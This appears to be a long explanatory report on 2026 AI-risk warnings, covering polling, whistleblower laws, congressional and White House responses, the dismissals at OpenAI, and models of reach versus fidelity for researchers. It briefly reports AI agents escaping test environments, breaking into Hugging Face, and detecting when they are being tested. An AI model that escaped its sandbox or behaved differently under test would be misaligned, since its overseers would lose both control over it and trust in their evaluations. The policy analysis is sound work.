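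People agree more on what to do about AI. In a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

### Why before-and-after polls can't isolate the coverage

If a pollster had asked Americans the same question on 1 and 15 September and found a ten-point rise in the share who feared extinction, Coxon's thread would have been one of several possible explanations. The wiki takeover, Pachocki's call for caution and Amodei's appeal for a slowdown all made news in the same fortnight. Politico began its poll the day after Amodei's appeal.

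Data centres also influenced opinion, and many people did not need the press to notice them. In March, 65 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their community, most commonly because of electricity costs, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). Someone who already resents AI because of a power bill may be more willing to tell a pollster that it is dangerous.

The test escapes are harder to separate from their coverage, because hardly anyone outside the companies could have known about them without a news report. It is more useful to compare how people respond to reports of what AI systems did with how they respond to reports of what researchers fear, but a before-and-after poll mixes the two responses.

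The longest series of polls also can't isolate the effect of coverage. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in early August 2023. Those eight months included the best-known warnings of 2023 and the surge in AI coverage, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT during that time.

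The figure then barely moved, at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026, despite three more years of warnings, including Leike's and Sharma's. Perhaps the people whom warnings can persuade were already persuaded by 2023, or perhaps growing familiarity with AI offset the new warnings. Concern about particular harms could still grow while the overall figure held steady. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026.

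Better designs exist. Pollsters can question the same people repeatedly, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did in spring and again in June and July. A third wave after September could have shown who changed their minds and whether they had seen the thread. But the thread might not explain the change, because people who follow AI researchers on X differ from people who don't. A pollster who happened to be interviewing when Coxon posted could compare people questioned on 7 September with people questioned on the 10th, when little else had changed. Or a researcher could take people who had never seen the thread and show it to a random half of them, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines. That would isolate the thread's effect, but it may be hard to find enough Americans who have heard nothing about it.

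### Concern, priority and action

People may believe that AI could end humanity without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument carried out between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely yet left AI out of their top two.

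About 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a priority. That is 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with the 6 per cent of all voters who made AI a priority. In this poll, at least, believing that AI will probably kill everyone made almost no difference to whether someone treated it as a political issue.

"Don't care" is too strong, though. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose the price of food and a relative's medical care and still care about a third. Others may think no politician could do anything about AI. Some of those who answered "likely" may not have meant it the way they would when talking about rain. AI researchers' own median answers were only 5 or 10 per cent, and if a quarter of American voters really expected humanity to end, they would probably behave differently.

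Earlier and broader surveys also found that AI ranked low. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, reports that voters worry more about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control. It also reports that the share of people worried by AI has fallen over three years, to about four in ten.

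Support for a policy falls between concern and action. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and they aren't asked to weigh a higher price or a lost job. An elected official can learn from the poll that few voters would object to such a law, but not whether anyone would change their vote over it.

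The staff of The Argument expect priorities to change once people feel the effects themselves. In their poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI has gone furthest. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had shown for years that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. An extinction warning can't work in quite that way, because the event that would convince everyone is the one the warning is meant to prevent. Smaller incidents, like the one that horrified the focus groups, may be the closest substitute. The poll came before the July escapes and Coxon's thread, so the 6 per cent may have grown since.

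## Do quieter official channels get further with governments than the press does?

Voters who rank AI low among their concerns put little pressure on politicians, but researchers can take a warning directly to officials. The table shows the main ways to do this in late 2026. The American federal law in the third row is only a proposal.

| Route | Who can use it | What it accepts | Protection | What the public learns |
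|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who manage serious AI risks; other employees for breaches of the law | A specific danger of catastrophe, or a breach | Ban on retaliation and on contracts that silence staff | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 |
| EU AI Office tool | People who work for or with an AI company | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | Anonymity, and EU whistleblower law | Little, unless the office takes action |
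| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, neglect of a specific danger | Reinstatement and double back pay | Depends on who receives the report |
| Testimony | People whom legislators invite | Facts, forecasts and advice | Little, unless it concerns a breach of law | Usually everything |
| Private briefing | Anyone who can get a meeting | Facts, forecasts and advice | Little, unless it concerns a breach of law | Little or nothing |
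| *International AI Safety Report* | Invited experts | Published evidence | Seldom needed | Everything |

### What California's law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

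Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" that comes from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

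They can take the report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Journalists aren't on the list. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law, which includes any materially false or misleading statement by the company about catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that employees previously had no protected way to correct such statements.

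An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters more than the fine.

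LawAI also points out that it is unclear exactly which employees count as responsible for serious incidents, and that contractors and outside evaluators have no protection. A danger that might kill 49 people falls below the threshold. The attorney general can receive a report of catastrophic risk but has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law.

### The federal bill and the European tool

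The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover many more people. It would apply to almost any employer, include former staff and contractors, and set no minimum number of deaths. Those covered could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, and no contract could take these rights away.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who support the bill, write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. That description is a little generous, because the text also requires a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. An employee who reports a danger that the company is already working on might therefore have a weaker claim.

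The bill doesn't protect people who go to the press either. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add protection for public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

The EU already has a rule of this kind. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in complicated cases, and the directive also protects people who go public if officials don't act in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language.

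The tool accepts only reports of breaches of the law. But the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of them, so a company that ignored the danger could be breaking the law before anyone was hurt. It is less clear how much the directive would help a researcher in San Francisco with an American employer.

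### Could Coxon have used a disclosure law?

If Jacob Coxon had sent his seven posts to California's attorney general instead of putting them on X, he might not have counted as someone responsible for serious incidents, because he worked on pretraining. The act might not even have covered Anthropic. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, though Anthropic may have passed it by September.

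A bigger problem was that Coxon's warning wasn't specific. The death of everyone on Earth would exceed the 50-person threshold, but he was predicting where the race would lead, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. An investigator would have had no failed test or document to examine and no manager to question.

The federal bill would have covered Coxon as a former employee, whatever his job. He would still have needed reason to believe that someone had neglected a "substantial and specific" danger, and courts have long applied similar wording to government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen and what it would be. Teresa Chambers, who led the US Park Police, had told the Washington Post that a parkway near the capital often had two officers on patrol instead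 of the recommended four, and that accidents had increased. Anyone could check both claims, and she eventually won her job back. Coxon named a harm and a date, but experts disagree widely about how likely the harm is, and no single company could end the race that worried him.

Some of what he said could have become a usable report. He told Axios that AI models can detect when someone is testing them. If a company had published a safety assessment that relied on such tests without mentioning this problem, an employee could argue that the company had misled the public about catastrophic risk. The employee would need the published assessment and an internal record showing what the company knew at the time. Even then, the company would have a defence under SB 53 if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

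A warning can also be specific but concern too small a harm for some legal protections. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who saw, before the break-in at Hugging Face, that OpenAI's agents might escape from their test environment. Reporting this would be close to an ideal disclosure, because it concerns a weakness in one system that engineers can fix. The federal bill would probably protect the employee if OpenAI had done nothing about the weakness. California's rule on catastrophic risk probably wouldn't, since a break-in that hurt nobody falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

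Disclosure laws are therefore a poor fit for a researcher who thinks the whole industry is being reckless. They work better for someone who knows that a particular company has hidden a result, skipped a test or ignored a flaw.

### Where a forecast fits better

Legislators can listen to a forecast without having to prove that anyone did wrong. On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The senators heard the probability, the event and the date together, though nobody has measured what they remembered. By contrast, most headlines about Coxon left out at least one of the equivalent details. Kokotajlo also submitted a longer written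 version, which anyone can read.

The drawback of hearings is that legislators decide whom to invite. Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). She probably wouldn't have invited a 27-year-old who had spent four months at Anthropic if his thread hadn't made him famous. For a researcher without a senior title, publicity may be the easiest way to get invited to a hearing.

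Private briefings let politicians ask basic questions without embarrassment. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged one for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named the speakers in advance, but the public could not learn from it what they would tell the senators.

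The campaign group ControlAI has published an unusually detailed account of such meetings. Its staff briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025, and found that most knew AI mainly through chatbots such as ChatGPT. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This is a good result for a small organisation, and it suggests that many legislators had never heard the argument from someone able to answer questions. But ControlAI was reporting on its own work, and politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse. Signing also commits them to much less than voting would.

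The *International AI Safety Report* reaches many governments at once and records where experts disagree. But it is slow, and the evidence in the 2026 edition stops before that summer's break-ins. Because it reviews published evidence, it also leaves out anything that only a company's staff have seen.

### An expert report that helped to produce a law

SB 53 is the best example here of quiet advice leading to binding rules. In the bill's opening findings, the California Legislature refers to an expert report on frontier AI that the governor had commissioned and to testimony from its own hearings, but doesn't mention media coverage.

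In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, after a loud public argument in which Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53.

SB 53 may have passed because it required less of companies than the earlier bill, rather than because expert advice succeeded where public warnings had failed. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, along with labour and AI safety groups. The public argument over the earlier bill may also have persuaded Newsom that he needed to sign something. The findings show which sources legislators were willing to cite, but politicians might prefer to cite an expert report even if a newspaper first got their attention.

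### What would show that coverage changed a decision?

Good evidence that press coverage caused a government decision would show not only that the decision came after the coverage, but also that officials weren't already planning it, that they referred to the coverage in emails or drafts, and that nothing else important happened at the same time. It would also help to compare these officials with similar ones who had seen less of the coverage. Hardly any case meets all of these tests.

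The effect of press coverage is easier to see in one company's decision than in most government decisions. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down "in the face of media coverage", while the law offered little protection. The complaint concerned a single agreement that OpenAI could change itself, and readers could think the agreement unfair without judging whether AI might kill everyone.

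The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is harder to credit to either channel. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May that year. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May, and Sunak said the next day that his government was looking at it carefully. He announced the summit on 7 June. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

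The order of events is equally consistent with the summit resulting from coverage of the statement or from the private meeting. Sunak's government had also already promised £100 million in April for a team to work on AI safety. The statement probably made the summit easier to justify in public, and a planning document dated before 30 May would show whether it did more. The summit's declaration had no binding rules, but the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, so publicity may have helped create one of the quiet channels.

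### What politicians did after the Coxon thread

Politicians reacted to Coxon within two days. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported lawmakers' calls for new rules, and Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". Lichtenberg reported that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

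The table lists the main American responses. Several rested on plans that politicians had made before Coxon posted on 8 September.

| Response | When | Already under way on 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell" | Within about 48 hours | No |
| Sanders promises a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence | 9 September | Possibly |
| Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems | By 15 September | Yes, the bill existed |
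| Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promote their Frontier Act | By 15 September | Yes, introduced in July |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill for a human-operated "kill switch" gets a new push | By 15 September | Yes, the bill existed |
| President Trump and AI executives sign a voluntary accord | 29 September | No sign of it |

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) overstates the change when it credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation, which it says a decade of hearings hadn't managed. Six senators, including the Republicans Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act 16 months earlier. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act, which would require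 audits and transparency reports, also had support from both parties when it was introduced.

Coverage of the warnings may still have got these bills more attention. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, writes that the warnings revived several of the bills. That is a reporter's judgement, but a reasonable one, since Congress had dozens of AI bills to choose from and little time. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal gave a different reason, writing to congressional leaders that the "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about what such agents could do. Their letter is therefore better evidence that the incidents had an effect than that Coxon's forecast did.

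Sanders seems to have responded more directly to the people giving the warnings. He wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future, Fortune reported. But he had already called for regulation, so the thread may have affected when he spoke and whom he quoted more than the policy he wanted.

House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before a six-week recess that would last until after the November election. In mid-October, Congress was still working on the yearly defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons had proposed adding nearly the same whistleblower protections to the bill in June, before both the break-ins and the thread. Law360's *House, Senate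 Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had published a new framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI.

### Why did Trump sign an accord?

On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Fifteen days later, he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of its board review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text adds that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

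The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to Rugaber and colleagues. If so, media coverage probably contributed to the meeting, because most people know about AI incidents and researchers' warnings only through the media. Coxon's part is much harder to isolate. Between his thread and the accord, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, as PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported. An election was also approaching, and many voters were angry about data centres.

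The accord also fell far short of what Coxon or Sanders wanted. Companies would still check themselves, with help from an auditor, and courts could not enforce a promise that is only morally binding. Amodei said at the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Trump may have been responding to public fear by reassuring people, without accepting that the fear was justified.

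### The letter from lab employees

In July 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees combined the two approaches by addressing a letter to the US government and publishing it, which let reporters cover it. Their request for tools to pace AI development was fairly specific, and officials could hardly dismiss them as ill-informed outsiders, since the group included company founders.

A joint letter has practical advantages over a resignation. The signatories agree on the words in advance, which leaves less room for a reporter to build the story around one person's career. A company would also find it hard to fire hundreds of people, including its own leaders, for signing. And those who sign keep their jobs, so they can keep working on the problem and watching what happens.

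It is hard to find a decision that the letter caused. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the Frontier Act the same month, but they had published a draft AI framework in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The controls, audits and board committees in the September accord aren't tools for pacing development. The letter may have had less visible effects, such as making it safer for Coxon's colleagues to support him in September. But the available evidence suggests it achieved less with the government than one might have expected from such senior signatories.

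### Delay, secrecy and capture

Quiet channels can take so long that a warning is out of date before anyone acts. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still showed it in committee in July 2026. Even under the act, an employee who suffered retaliation might have to wait 180 days for the Department of Labor before going to court. If Coxon's deadline of the end of 2030 were right, that wait would be more than a tenth of the time remaining when he posted.

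Secrecy protects the person who reports and can keep dangerous technical details from people who might use them, but it also makes it hard for the public to tell whether officials did their job. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports the office has reviewed. Readers might learn from it that four employees had reported a danger, but not what the danger was or whether it still existed. Large companies must give monthly updates to employees who use their internal channels, but the act doesn't require the attorney general to update employees who report to the office.

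The public may also hear nothing about an incident. Companies must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, but the act's definition mostly covers those that cause deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, or in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have met that definition. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI announced it.

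Regulatory capture is the tendency of officials to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. AI regulation seems especially prone to it because the companies have so much of the expertise. LawAI warns that California's agencies need specialists to assess the reports they receive, and such people are easiest to find in the industry. Still, a company's support for a law doesn't prove capture. Anthropic supported SB 53, but two groups that represent technology companies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The press has a similar weakness, since articles about a product are more favourable when they quote only people with a stake in it.

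A legal channel can also disappear. The draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Depending on the final wording, a researcher who had planned to use SB 53 could lose its protection and have only a weaker federal version.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that began with contact outside the company, but not with the press. The company had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October.

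OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out. It didn't say what information the researchers had mishandled.

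The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited his communication with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving further details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

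Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. The messages to METR, the written policy and how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material would help settle the question. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping some of this private, but outsiders can't check its claim without it.

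The case also exposes a gap in the law, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect disclosures to METR, which is not a government body or part of OpenAI. If OpenAI punished Korbak for what he told METR, he might have no claim under either text, even though the company had invited METR in. He would be in a stronger position if he had raised a specific danger with a manager and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

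Retaliation is hard to establish from outside. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denied. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the real reason.

Other employees may become more cautious whichever side is right. The three researchers wrote that how OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". SB 53 requires courts to consider this chilling effect when deciding whether to restrain an employer, but employees who keep quiet never go to court. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They also posted it on X, and the dispute became international news.

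## How should a researcher weigh reach against distortion?

People with a warning, like the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, can use more than one channel. They have to decide whom to tell first, what words to use, and how much distortion to accept for a larger audience. Rough arithmetic shows when the larger audience is worth the distortion.

### A model of reach and fidelity

Suppose a warning reaches *R* people. A share *f* of them (the fidelity) take away the claim that the researcher made, and each does an amount of good *b*, perhaps by supporting a sensible law. The rest take away something else, and each does an amount of harm *h*, perhaps by deciding that all such warnings are hype. The warning's total value is

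*R* [*fb* − (1 − *f*)*h*].

The part in brackets is the average effect per person reached. It is zero when

*f* = *h* / (*b* + *h*).

If fidelity is below this threshold, reaching a person does more harm than good on average, so a bigger audience makes things worse. With *b* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, the threshold is one third.

The table uses those values to compare a broadcast with a briefing for twelve officials. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI warning.

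| Channel | People reached | Fidelity | Average effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, clear interview | 10,000,000 | 40% | +0.10 | +1,000,000 |
| Broadcast, muddled interview | 10,000,000 | 30% | −0.05 | −500,000 |
| Briefing | 12 | 90% | +0.85 | +10.2 |

A drop of ten percentage points in fidelity turns a large gain into a large loss, and few researchers could predict an audience's understanding that precisely. Wording is therefore worth a lot of effort. With these values, each extra percentage point of fidelity adds 150,000 to the broadcast's total, while another million viewers at 40 per cent fidelity would add only 100,000.

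The briefing looks almost worthless because the table treats an official as one more viewer. It would match the better broadcast if each official could do about 98,000 times as much good or harm as a viewer. That is believable for a committee chair who decides whether a bill gets a vote, but not for a legislator with no part in AI policy. A private briefing may also distort the warning less. Stan points out that Bernie Sanders's private briefing for senators removed some of the pressure to perform for cameras.

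People who disagree about publicity often disagree about *h*, the harm of a misunderstanding relative to the good of a correct understanding. If *h* is 0.1, coverage does more good than harm when over 9 per cent of the audience understands correctly, so almost any coverage helps. If *h* is 2, the threshold is 67 per cent, and few broadcasts would reach it.

The harm also depends on what people get wrong. A viewer who forgets "within ten years" still knows roughly what the researcher fears. One who thinks today's chatbots are about to kill everyone may feel deceived when that doesn't happen, and one who remembers only that AI is immensely powerful may invest in it. A researcher preparing for an interview may do better to focus on preventing the one or two worst misreadings than to try to get every caveat across.

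### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that people who understand a warning respond as the researcher hoped. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought worries about existential risk from specialist blogs to the bestseller lists. It also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Readers who understand a danger can decide that they should build the technology first.

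It also treats the broadcast and the briefing as alternatives, though each can make the other more valuable. An official who understands the warning but never hears about it from voters may do nothing, and worried voters achieve little if no official knows what to propose.

A researcher's warning may damage the credibility of colleagues who had no say in it. When the press linked the American heatwave of 1988 to global warming, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider was pleased by the attention but feared that climate scientists would lose some of their credibility after one cold, wet summer (*The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, 1988). Similarly, if everyone is still alive in 2031, many people will remember "by the end of the decade" from Coxon's warning and conclude that AI researchers were wrong. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent would be consistent with everyone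 surviving, but fewer people are likely to remember it.

An organisation can suffer in the same way. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Transformer reported that Sherman said he regretted the wording, but the center still had to distance itself from it.

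Publicity is also hard to undo. A researcher can follow a private report with a public one, but can't make ten million people forget a broadcast. To use invented numbers again, suppose that going public is worth 100 today but only 80 in three months, because attention will have moved on. A private report has a chance *q* of getting the danger fixed, which would be worth 200. Reporting privately and going public only if nothing happens is then worth

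200*q* + 80(1 − *q*),

which is more than 100 if *q* is above one in six. So it can make sense to try officials first even if they probably won't act. This assumes that the researcher stays free to speak later. An employer who learns of the report might cut off access to the evidence, and some dangers won't wait three months.

### The unilateralist's curse

Thousands of people work at frontier labs, and any one of them could have posted a thread like Coxon's. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each member of a group can act alone, even if all of them mean well, the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

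In their model, each person estimates an action's value with some random error. Suppose that publishing a certain warning would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that the errors are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher will publish if the error is larger than +1, which happens with a probability *p* of about 0.16. The chance that at least one of *n* researchers publishes is

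1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This is about 50 per cent for four researchers, 58 per cent for five and 97 per cent for twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or unusually reckless.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each can require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. If the true values of possible actions vary around zero as much as people's errors in estimating them do, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on one above 1. People can also leave the decision to an institution or a majority vote, or at least imagine how such a vote would go. American microbiologists chose a collective approach in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar the next year.

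In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he had to decide alone whether to tell anyone. At first he vowed not to. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

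The main objection is that history has many admirable unilateralists. Most people with the clearance to read the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so Daniel Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether conformity would have served humanity better in the past. But they reply that people may remember successful unilateralists better than failed ones, and that the vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on their concession.

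They also accept that the curse matters less where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, as they do here. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied. When colleagues stay silent for fear of losing their jobs, their silence is poor evidence that a warning would do harm.

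A researcher can partly test whether colleagues' silence is a reason to hold back by asking those they trust why they haven't spoken. Fear of losing their shares is no reason for the researcher to stay quiet, but concern that speaking would show criminals how to do harm is a good one. The unilateralist's curse is a much stronger argument against publishing a new method for making a pathogen than against repeating a fear that several chief executives have already expressed.

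### For and against the mass media

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement of that name, grew wary of the mass media after some bad experiences. Vaughan (2017), writing for the centre in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compares the mass media to the party game in which children whisper a message along a line. The main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. A 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis had explored when this makes sense, but the version that reached newspaper readers was "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

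Vaughan judges a method of communication by how many ideas it can convey, in what depth, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether people are in a mood to change their minds. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four counts, while a long conversation does well. Vaughan also warns that if awareness of an idea spreads faster than goodwill towards it, fewer people could ever accept it.

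This is good advice for someone recruiting people to a complicated philosophy, but an AI researcher may need the public to understand only one claim and its conditions. The researcher may also think there are only a few years to act on it, and a weekend conference can't reach enough people in that time. Vaughan also has no data on what readers understood from the quoted headlines, so the bad ones may have done less damage than the centre feared.

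Advocates of constant press work, by contrast, argue that most people know almost nothing about AI risk, that people forget any story within days, and that one bad interview hardly matters if several good ones follow. On this view, *h* is small, and researchers should accept nearly every invitation.

The forum post *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* also favours the general public as an audience, but its reasoning undermines the idea that bad interviews don't matter. It argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially on the first attempt, and that a failed first attempt makes the next one harder. The author therefore worries that small protests might leave many people associating AI risk with "crazy fringe protestors". A clumsy interview could do similar damage. The Harvard event fits the claim that newcomers are easiest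 to persuade, although few newcomers were there.

In the comments, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such risks, reports that a leading AI professor speaking on a channel the audience trusts worked best in its own research. Longer items also had more effect. If these results hold up, a researcher with one free afternoon would do better to spend it on one long interview than on six short ones. Another commenter points out that many employees know AI mainly as something their boss makes them use, with poor results, so a researcher who says that AI is improving fast can sound to them like their boss.

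Transformer blames the AI safety community for relying too long on private meetings and dense blog posts. In its account, industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals filled the gap. Two years earlier, 17 prominent safety experts were surveyed about the community's mistakes, and insularity was one of the main complaints. Secrecy can also damage credibility. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the stated motives of people who work through back-room deals.

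The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement would take up causes such as data centres and child safety, and might drop existential risk. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will deal with AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up.

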